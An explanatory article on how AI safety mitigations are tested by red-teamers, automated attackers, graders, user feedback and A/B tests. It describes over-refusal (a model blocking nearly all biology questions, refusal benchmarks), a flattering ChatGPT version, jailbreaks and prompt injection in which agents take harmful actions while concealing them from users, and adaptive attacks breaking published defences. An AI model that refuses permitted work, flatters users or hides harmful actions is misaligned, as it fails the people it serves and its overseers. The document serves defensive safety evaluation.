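# Human evaluation of AI safety measures: red-teamers, user feedback and live experiments

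## What does it mean to test a safety change in an AI system?

A safety mitigation is any change meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as new training, a filter on certain topics or a rule for handling a distressed user. A mitigation that blocks misuse is also called a safeguard. The developer has to find out whether the change works and how much it hinders people who use the system for ordinary things. Software can do part of that testing. The rest depends on people, who attack the system, judge its answers, complain about it, or use it while the developer compares one version with another.

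In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against its use for biological weapons. One is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. When it flags something, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and narrowed what it blocked in August. Staff rewrote the rules that separate forbidden from permitted content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then went to the weaker model.

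That figure counts every diverted request, whether or not it should have been diverted, so it does not settle whether the new filter is better. Anthropic reported only that the new classifier still "generally" fires on dangerous requests, and gave no number.

### Two ways for a filter to fail

A filter of this kind can let a harmful answer through, which engineers call a false negative. It can also block a harmless request, which is a false positive or, in the term used from here on, a false refusal. Suppose a tester sends it 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

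| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| **100 harmful requests** | 90 (correct) | 10 (harmful answers get through) |
| **100 harmless requests** | 5 (false refusals) | 95 (correct) |

The filter misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. Neither number means much alone. A filter that blocks all 200 requests lets no harmful answer through but refuses every harmless request, and switching the filter off reverses the two results. Most classifiers give each request a score and block those above a threshold, so a developer can always lower the threshold to get fewer harmful answers and more false refusals, without the classifier becoming any better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

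The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 initially refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the firm Vals AI. Anthropic had chosen this caution. Its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The announcement also says that after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

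A developer can identify a real improvement by measuring both missed attacks and wrongful refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both for an earlier weapons filter tested by Anthropic researchers. With the filter, the model refused over 95% of a set of attacks kept out of the filter's training, compared with 14% without it. Refusals on production traffic (real users' conversations with a deployed system) rose by 0.38 percentage points.

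Such small fractions matter because harmful requests are rare. If one in 1,000 real conversations is harmful, then 100,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the filter in the table stops 90 of them. It also blocks 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false refusals. About 98% of the conversations it blocks are therefore harmless, even though its results on the balanced test looked reasonably good.

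The measured rate also depends on which conversations are counted. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis saw the model hand over to a weaker Anthropic model on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI's figure was nearly 100%. All three figures can be right, because the same filter fires at very different rates depending on the user's work, such as teaching biology or writing novels.

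The table is also limited because it covers only blocking and allowing. In describing GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI argued that a strict choice between refusing and complying suits openly malicious requests but works badly for "dual-use" subjects. A question about a virus, for example, may deserve a general answer without the laboratory detail. A tester then has to judge how much the answer gives away and who would find it useful.

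### Automated tests and their graders

Most safety testing begins with an automated evaluation, in which software sends prompts to the model and scores the answers without a person involved in each step. A typical example is the refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which uses several thousand requests in six languages. All of them break xAI's safety policy, and a separate model decides whether Grok assisted or refused. Such tests are easy to repeat after every change. On its own, though, this one would also give a perfect score to a model that refused every request, even harmless ones.

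Other test sets guard against that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry describes 450 prompts that mix harmless questions that merely sound dangerous (how to "kill" a frozen computer program would be one) with similar questions that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data has one set of prompts that a model should answer and another that it should refuse. Developers now often publish results for both kinds of prompt, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models had. The safety instructions that Anthropic's website adds to each conversation improved the handling of harmful requests, so testing the model alone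 can give different results from testing the product.

Every such test needs a grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. When the prompts are attacks, the usual summary is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that the grader counts as having produced a harmful answer ÷ all attempts

An attack's measured success rate depends on the grader that judges the answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical answers to eight automated graders from published research. Some graders look only for stock phrases of refusal, some are classifiers, and some are general language models with a written instruction to judge harm. A researcher who labelled the 520 answers that one model, Llama 3, gave under one attack counted 26 as harmful, a success rate of 5.0%. One classifier counted 10 (1.9%) and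 missed most of the fake news and fake reviews. Another counted 40 (7.7%), but the researcher agreed with only 6 of them. Nearly all the rest were refusals, many of them to requests about bombs or other weapons. A developer who switched graders between two versions of a product could report a fourfold change in the success rate even if the answers were the same.

### Four kinds of evidence from people

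Attackers, expert judges, users and live experiments each provide human evidence on a different question, though people often group them together as "human evaluation".

Red-teamers test whether a safeguard can be broken. They deliberately try to make a system fail, in order to find weaknesses before others do. Some work for a bounty, a payment for a reported weakness that meets stated criteria. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack strategy that gets harmful answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden domain. The British government's AI Security Institute nevertheless made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. A successful attack proves that the safeguard can be broken, but it doesn't show how many biology students the filter turns away.

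If an attacker gets an answer past the filter, someone must still decide whether the answer was bad. For technical subjects that takes an expert, because a confident page of chemistry may be dangerous or may be nonsense. Wan and colleagues noticed this difficulty in their own labelling. An annotator who programs can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Experts can also help decide what to allow before anyone tests the filter, as they did when Anthropic rewrote its biology rules. But they cannot tell from a set of selected answers how often such answers occur in real use.

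User feedback reveals the problems people notice, such as being blocked. Soon after Fable 5 appeared, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* remarked that examples of its cybersecurity and biology filters firing were already spreading online, and that the filters looked quite sensitive. Users could complain because the system told them when a filter had fired. They are much less likely to report a wrong medical answer that sounds right, and someone who has extracted weapons advice has no reason to report it.

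Live experiments measure how a change affects real use, usually through an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. Suppose half the users get the old biology filter and half get the new one. Because the assignment is random, a lasting difference between large groups is probably due to the filter. The developer can then see whether people rephrase their questions less or come back more often. A developer can also run a new safeguard silently on production traffic before letting it block anything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a filter that flagged 0.05% of traffic. But behaviour is a poor guide to whether users are better off, and in 2025 a version of ChatGPT that flattered users passed OpenAI's pre-launch checks.

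So a filter can withstand every red-teamer and still infuriate its users, and both findings can be correct.

### Malicious users and well-meaning ones

The examples so far mostly concern users who want something dangerous. Other mitigations protect users who intend no harm but may be at risk themselves, such as someone who mentions suicide or an eating disorder to a chatbot. These mitigations often aren't filters. In tests before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic found that some of the model's replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than its predecessors', and largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's website. For its voice model GPT-Live, OpenAI built a system that can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources on the screen. Blocking is seldom the right measure of success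 for these mitigations, because a curt refusal to talk to a suicidal user may itself be a failure.

Developers already test the two problems separately because the harm comes about differently in each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists jailbreaks under robustness and simulated mental-health conversations under another heading. An attacker searches for a weak point and can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An average block rate of 99% therefore gives little protection against a persistent attacker, and a determined red-teamer is the natural test.

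For a user in distress, what matters is how the system usually replies, perhaps over weeks, and whether the person is better or worse for it. Clinicians can judge the replies, users can say something about how they felt, and a live experiment can in principle detect a difference between two versions. The same experiment is nearly useless for testing safeguards against weapons misuse. If one user in a million seeks a weapon, a trial with 100,000 users on each version would include an average of 0.1 such users per version.

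The division is not strict, since OpenAI's mental-health tests use adversarial simulated users and red-teamers can play vulnerable people. Still, a developer who reports only jailbreak results has disclosed little about how the system treats distressed users, and treating those users well is no evidence that it handles requests about weapons safely.

### An early study of human attackers

Much of the present practice goes back to a large experiment at Anthropic, which *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks, though about 50 workers made roughly 80% of them. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success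 from 0 to 4.

The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and of four types. The first type was a plain model with no safety mitigation. The second had a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third used rejection sampling, in which software generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a scoring model ranked least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that the scoring model rates highly. The scoring model had learned from workers' choices between pairs of replies. Workers got a model at random and did not know which.

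The best-known result is that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. This holds for the scoring model's harmlessness score, but Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any type in the workers' own ratings. The score also somewhat favors the models trained on human feedback, because they were explicitly trained to do well on it, so the finding is suggestive but weaker than its usual summary.

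Two other results have held up better. Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack overall, but the researchers judged that those models tended to be harmless by being evasive, which is another form of the trade-off in the table above. The prompt full of good examples had looked effective in earlier automated tests but gave little or no protection against people. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that fixed test prompts may be less adversarial than a live conversation.

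They also had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the transcripts. Agreement on what counted as a successful attack was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The researchers were also unsure whether a worker who had asked for bomb-making instructions could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

In 2022, crowdworkers mostly got offensive or unethical remarks out of a model that had no separate filters. Red-teamers today also spend hundreds of hours on systems that do have them, looking for one strategy that works across a whole forbidden domain. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a release for general use that such filters still guard.

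## Do human attackers find failures that automated attacks miss?

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, crowdworkers got past a safety prompt that had looked effective in automated tests. Automated attacks have improved a great deal since then, and a developer can now have one AI model attack another, read its replies and try again thousands of times. When people and software pursue the same well-defined goal, the best software of 2026 beats most people. But people also find failures that nobody had thought to set as a goal, and published comparisons barely cover those.

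### The case for people

Human attackers read the system's replies and adjust their next attempt. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems by solving puzzles. One user solved a puzzle on the 12th attempt, building each try on the replies to earlier ones, while a script working on a different puzzle needed 614 attempts. Across the site, successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Some of that gap exists because people rarely write scripts for puzzles they can solve by hand in two minutes.

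People also know things that never appear in the conversation. A nurse has an idea of what a frightened patient might type, and a chemist can see which missing step makes a recipe useless. Software that attacks well may still lack the knowledge to judge whether an attack worked. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated graders but describes human graders as preferable, because for some goals only a specialist could tell whether the answer was harmful.

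The best argument for using human attackers is that they can find failures nobody defined in advance. An automated attacker needs a goal and a rule for scoring success, and anything outside the rule earns no score, however alarming it is. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A grader looking for forbidden words would have passed such a reply if the words were harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call such discoveries "unknown unknowns" and consider them valuable even when the exercise yields no statistics.

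### The case for software

Automated attacks make far more attempts than manual ones, averaging 472.5 per session against 8.0 in Mulla and colleagues' data. One script succeeded only on attempt 614, and the researchers think a person would have given up after dozens. A person working by hand will therefore usually miss a weakness that appears once in 500 attempts, while a script has a better than even chance of finding it.

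Volume can even stand in for ingenuity. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without disguising them in any way. They asked each one 50 times, on a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. An earlier study with a different grader had reported 31% for a single try. (Many of the requests weren't very harmful, so the increase matters more here than the level.)

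Automated attempts are also usually cheaper. The clearest price comparison comes from a neighbouring field, computer network testing. Lin et al. (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, report that some versions of their AI system cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. According to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, the system came second overall and outperformed 90% of the human participants. It also raised more false alarms than they did, which people have to spend time checking.

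Automated attacks are also easier to repeat. A developer who retrains a filter every few weeks cannot repeat a human exercise under the same conditions, because the red-teamers have learned from the last round. Software can rerun the same attacks after every change to check that the change has not reopened an old weakness, which engineers call regression testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces an AI model trained to attack other models, gives speed as a main reason for automating, because human exercises take so long to design and run that they limit how quickly the company can find new failures and improve its safeguards. Human exercises also produce too few examples to train a model on.

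In OpenAI's earlier experience, automated attackers either repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that the company met while developing its GPT-Red attacker. When the attacker trained against a single defending model, it often settled into a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different defenders made it look for the particular weaknesses of each.

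### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written in advance, which the tester sends regardless of how the system replies. An adaptive attacker changes the next attempt based on how the safeguard responds. This distinction is separate from the one between people and software. For example, a list of attacks that people wrote is still a fixed test, and GPT-Red is software that adapts.

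Scores on fixed tests overstate how well a safeguard will hold against real attackers, who have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks in the test. The developer may also have trained on those attacks or close variants, and the attacks were usually written to beat some other, often weaker, system.

A large competition in late 2025 shows how big the gap can be. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models worked as agents that could use tools such as email or a code editor. Participants planted instructions in material the agent would read, an attack known as prompt injection. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it.

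Afterwards, the researchers tested all the models on a sample of the successful attacks. None of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 only on those attacks would have found no failures, even though participants attacking it directly had succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-5.6, a newer model. They replayed human attacks from the competition and none worked, though a grading error made one look successful. GPT-Red then attacked the same model live in the same kind of scenario, and a little under 4% of its attempts succeeded. That rate may understate the model's vulnerability, since GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and an unfamiliar attacker might attack differently. But the test also left out the protections that surround the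 model in OpenAI's products, which would have stopped some attacks.

Published defences have fared much worse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) broke 12 of them with adaptive attacks, most at success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to each target. It values human competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

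Fixed tests are still the right tool for regression testing. Developers want to know right away if a new filter lets through attacks that the old one blocked. Each attack needs several tries, though. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the same models they had worked on before, many failed the second time because a model's replies vary from one run to the next.

### What direct comparisons have found

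Mulla and colleagues' data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Most puzzles require the user to extract a secret, so software can verify success. Counting each user's work on each puzzle as one case, users solved 69.5% of the cases where they automated at least part of the work and 47.6% of those where they did everything by hand.

This evidence for automated attacks is weaker than it looks. People wrote and directed the scripts, and in 187 of the 347 automated pairings they also worked by hand. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and those who can write a script may be better attackers anyway. The sorting was also partly circular. The researchers began by labelling sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so someone who kept trying was more likely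 to end up in the automated group.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models working without human help on 70 puzzles from the same site, with ten runs per puzzle for nearly every model. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. The researchers report that models finished in minutes what typically took people hours or days. If the human times include breaks, as they do in Mulla and colleagues' analysis, the comparison overstates the difference in working time. The models tested date from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable.

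In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave attack software and human experts the same number of queries against a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The software found 47 validated failures, while the experts found 12 and missed one of the six categories entirely. The software's lead evidently didn't come just from making more attempts. However, there were only three experts, and three others might have found quite a different number. The researchers had also built the software around the same six categories they used to score both sides.

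Nasr and colleagues discuss in an appendix why human and automated attacks are hard to compare. Entrants in an open competition range from experts to beginners, so their average is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Attempt counts are also hard to compare, because a program may make many times more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. The researchers nevertheless compared a search program with competition entrants on 29 scenarios. The program succeeded on 69% of them, while the entrants, counted as one team, succeeded on all 29. Only three people had attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two. The team result also reflects its size, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the program had a single run of at most 800 queries.

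The most lopsided result, also among the most recent, comes from OpenAI. The company took scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the people when it couldn't test its attacks on the target, and considerably better when it could. So part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to adapt its attacks, and the rest from training.

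Wallace and colleagues describe the human figure as an average attack success rate, which is a poor guide to what the best entrants could have done together. GPT-5.1 also joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 71 percentage points, and I expect software to be the stronger attacker from now on for prompt injection with a stated goal.

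That conclusion does not stretch to every kind of safeguard.

Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations and on requests for forbidden content, the kind of request a biology filter has to stop. They add that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never tried. In all five comparisons, the attackers were told what to look for, so the results could not show whether software would have detected GPT-4o imitating its user.

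### One exercise, three counts

Studies disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose a developer wants to test a filter meant to stop a model from answering ten forbidden questions. It hires 20 people, who make 100 attempts each, and runs an automated attacker 20 times, with 2,000 attempts per run. Each run starts with no memory of the others, so one run is comparable to one person.

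| | 20 people | 20 software runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts** | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| **Successful attempts** | 30 | 200 |
| **Success per attempt** | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| **People or runs that succeed at least once** | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| **Questions on which anyone succeeds** | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The same exercise favors either people or software, depending on how the developer measures success. People look three times as effective per attempt, but software looks three times as effective when the developer counts how many attackers get through. People lead again on the number of questions that at least one attacker got answered, because the software runs kept finding the same five weak points.

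Real data show the same pattern. In Mulla and colleagues' study, only 0.03% of the 55,201 attempts at the hardest puzzle succeeded, but 14 of the 311 people who tried it (about 4.5%) solved it, and someone solved every one of the 30 puzzles. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition in which about 3% of 1.8 million attacks succeeded. The organisers then used the competition material to build a test that reached a success rate of nearly 100% against every agent they tried.

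Comparing attack methods that had different numbers of tries can make one look more effective when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 tries at each request, while the second had one. With 392 tries, even a method that works 1% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once.

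The right count depends on the decision. Success per attempt is useful for comparing two versions of a filter, provided the attackers and their effort stay the same. It is also useful for attacks that get one chance at each target. If an email agent reads 10,000 messages with planted instructions and 0.5% of them work, the attacker has succeeded 50 times. But success per attempt is a bad measure of cost. If a human attempt costs $2 and a software attempt costs 2 cents, each success in the table costs about $133 with people and $4 with software.

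The share of people who succeed is more useful for judging how much skill or persistence an attack takes. A company might accept a filter that 6 in 20 trained red-teamers can beat within 100 attempts if it expects to close most attackers' accounts after ten. This share applies to real misuse only to the extent that the testers resemble real attackers.

For weapons advice, the developer should ask whether anyone succeeded, because one success may be enough to cause harm and the attacker can pass the method on. The answer depends heavily on how many people tried and for how long, so it is a poor basis for ranking two systems that faced exercises of different sizes. It also matters little here whether people or software did better, because the developer has to block every question that either got the system to answer.

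### Dividing the work

Most researchers who have studied this recommend using both human and automated attacks. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should find promising attacks and software should then try variations on them. Their own results don't quite prove the point, since users who mixed manual and automated work solved 63.1% of their puzzles, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. But people may well have switched methods because a puzzle was hard, which would explain the lower success rate.

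People and automated attackers can divide the work. In OpenAI's test on an office vending machine, staff decided what would count as harm, and the attacking software, GPT-Red, worked out how to cause it. An AI agent ran the machine, setting prices and taking orders. Staff gave GPT-Red three goals, such as cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three goals against the real machine.

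CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that automation helps when an exercise has clear bounds, but that deciding what counts as a failure is often subjective. At one public red-teaming event, judges spent the whole weekend assessing reports by hand. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement because the field has no standard definition of success. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) favours continuous automated testing, with periodic human checks because automated graders are unreliable, especially in high-risk areas such as biology.

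For the biology filter, a biologist might start by finding one dangerous question that gets through. Software then rewrites it in 500 ways, following instructions that people wrote, and 40 of the versions also get through. The biologist reads those 40 answers and discards the ones that contain nothing dangerous. Engineers retrain the filter, and the software resends all 500 versions along with a set of harmless biology questions, to check whether the new filter refuses the harmless ones. If the filter passes, the 500 versions become a regression test for later changes. Because that test set is fixed, the biologist also has to try new attacks on the new filter.

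## What makes a good red-teamer?

Few people have every skill that red-teaming draws on. A biologist who tests a biology filter can recognize a dangerous answer but may be poor at getting the model to give one. Someone who has spent years getting round chatbots' safeguards may have the opposite problem. A developer who recruits for only one skill is likely to miss whole kinds of failure.

### Skills and the failures they reveal

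Experience in probing models is most useful for finding ways past a safeguard. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, interviewed red-teamers who described their methods as intuitive and developed over time. Beginners can succeed too. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, described in Inie, Stray and Derczynski's *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), people without computing training got past models' safeguards, although those who rated their own knowledge of such attacks highly tended to succeed more often. Experience probably matters more against strong safeguards such as Fable 5's. Britain's AI Security Institute got further against those in a brief test than the whole bounty programme had.

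A background in computer security draws a red-teamer's attention to the software around the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says that cybersecurity teams already test this software and argues that AI red teams should too. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request may still store its users' conversations in a database that anyone can open, and a tester who only knows how to write prompts won't look there.

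Subject experts find answers that are dangerous or wrong in ways a layperson would miss. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* mentions scientists who helped assess how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. OpenAI expects the demand for expertise to grow, because people need to know more to judge the answers of more capable models.

Red-teamers who know a language or community can find failures that outsiders miss. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), one researcher describes asking a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would harm the user's eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin it, with a sarcastic remark that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer was not to worry and to carry on. Someone testing only in English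 would have missed the fault in the Chinese answer. Even within a single language, people disagree about how harmful a conversation is. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did.

A good red-teamer writes reports that other people can use. OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers to record the exact prompts and answers, the type of problem, how serious it is and how they decided that. For the image generator DALL-E 3, the company used red-teamers' recorded prompts as the starting point for automated tests. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised way of keeping records, and many thought they should have one.

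### What a winning report took

A researcher at CSET has described winning the prize for best single submission in a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, protected by a second model. The organisers wanted faults that were missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model does well and badly. For example, according to the card, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single offensive answer would not contradict this, so entrants had to show that such answers were more common than the card implied.

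The researcher began in the usual way, by getting past the safeguards to obtain information about a biological attack. The judges suggested improvements, the researcher added statistics, and the report earned a bounty. On the second day the organisers introduced a higher tier, which required a substantial flaw and hundreds of samples to demonstrate it. The researcher was unsure how a flaw differed from a vulnerability and asked an organiser. A vulnerability is a particular way past the safeguards, while a flaw, in the contest's sense, is a broader weakness that makes the model unsuitable for something people might reasonably use it for.

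After that conversation, the researcher stopped trying to break in and looked for an ordinary use in which the model's tendency to invent things could hurt someone. Legal advice seemed a good candidate. The researcher first tested whether the model would agree with common misunderstandings of the law. It often did, but someone had to read each reply closely to be sure. The researcher then asked for summaries of laws that did not exist. These replies were much easier to check, because any summary had to be invented.

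Eight such prompts worked reliably. A judge replied that the report was close to earning the higher bounty but needed 20 different prompts, so the researcher wrote 12 more. The report won, and the model card gained a warning that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified adviser.

Very little of the winning work involved attacking the model. The researcher credits the win mainly to understanding what counted as a flaw, and also to knowing that the model would invent things and sensing where inventions do harm. One winner's account can't show what usually works, and the model was weaker than the leading ones of its day. But the account does show how much the judges shape the result. They had trouble grading samples in Japanese and Korean, so the organisers required all submissions to be in English. After that, a fault that appeared only in Korean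 could not win anything.

### Who does the work, and why

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when companies had hardly begun to set up red teams for language models. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many were also worried about harm. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. A few already did the work professionally, and another hoped to be hired to do it.

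The researchers started with the people who were most active in online discussions and then followed their recommendations, so the study covers people who work quietly less well than enthusiasts who publish their results. It is also mostly about men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

Curiosity is a good motive for red-teaming, but it doesn't spread people evenly over the problems that matter. Several interviewees doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was among the more serious harms. One said it didn't matter whether an AI said racist things. Even skilled volunteers would leave racist answers largely untested if they all thought this.

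The 2026 study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues covers a narrower group, 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. A few had worked with experts from outside computer science on other projects, but none had done so on red-teaming.

That narrowness affects what they test. Nineteen of the 22 studied single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and judges one reply. Such a test can't detect a chatbot that responds well to a lonely user's first message and badly after a month of daily conversation. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts for those that succeed. This approach suits automation but takes the definition of success as given.

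Those who reused older prompt collections usually adopted their definitions of harm. One participant chose mostly prompts about illegal activities because they considered false news about celebrities less severe. Another found that a popular collection of over 100 supposedly different harmful actions mostly repeated the same ones in different wording. A developer who tests a model on thousands of such prompts may believe the test is broad when it covers the same few dangers many times.

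Company red teams may be more varied. The researchers recruited people through public collections of data and code, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. The public collections still matter because other researchers and developers use them to test their own models.

### Recruiting and training

Developers can find red-teamers in several places. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare the working arrangements, and OpenAI's paper discusses when to use insiders and outsiders. The main trade-offs are these:

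| Source | What the developer gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowdworkers** | Many people at short notice | They may be unable to judge technical answers |
| **Contractors** | A ready-made team | Weak job security, and often no health benefits |
| **Subject experts** | Sound judgement of specialist answers | They may have little practice in attacking models |
| **Open competitions** | Backgrounds the company lacks | Coverage depends on who turns up |
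| **Staff** | Early access and knowledge of the system | They share the company's blind spots and may not feel free to refuse |

Labels such as "expert" and "staff" can mislead. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms. "Staff" may include people with no experience of attacking systems. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes companies that increasingly share red-teaming among policy analysts, product managers and others who may not know its vocabulary. Relying on staff volunteers can also be unfair. *Organization Matters* (2025) cites research showing that such work often falls to employees from marginalised groups and rarely helps their careers.

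Public events reach the most varied people. Over 2,000 volunteers attacked models at DEF CON in 2023, including novices and children. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise with the standards agency NIST that was open to all US residents and invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. Participants in a later challenge in Singapore looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages, which few companies could do with their own staff.

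Having many participants doesn't guarantee many points of view, because a few people tend to do most of the work, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. Success can also depend on a few people. If the 14 who solved Crucible's hardest puzzle hadn't taken part, it would have looked unsolvable. Neither case shows how unevenly discoveries of new kinds of failure are spread among red-teamers, which is what a developer would most like to know when deciding whether to hire ten more or keep the best two for longer.

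There is even less evidence on training. No published trial seems to have compared trained red-teamers with untrained ones on the same system. OpenAI's paper describes the instructions it gives red-teamers, such as how to use the interface and which risks to look at first, but not whether these instructions make them better at finding problems. A talk with an organiser and a short comment from a judge turned the CSET researcher's routine entry into the winning one, which suggests that feedback during an exercise may teach more than a briefing beforehand. This would be easy to test by giving half the participants comments on their first report, then comparing the two groups' second reports.

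### Disturbing material

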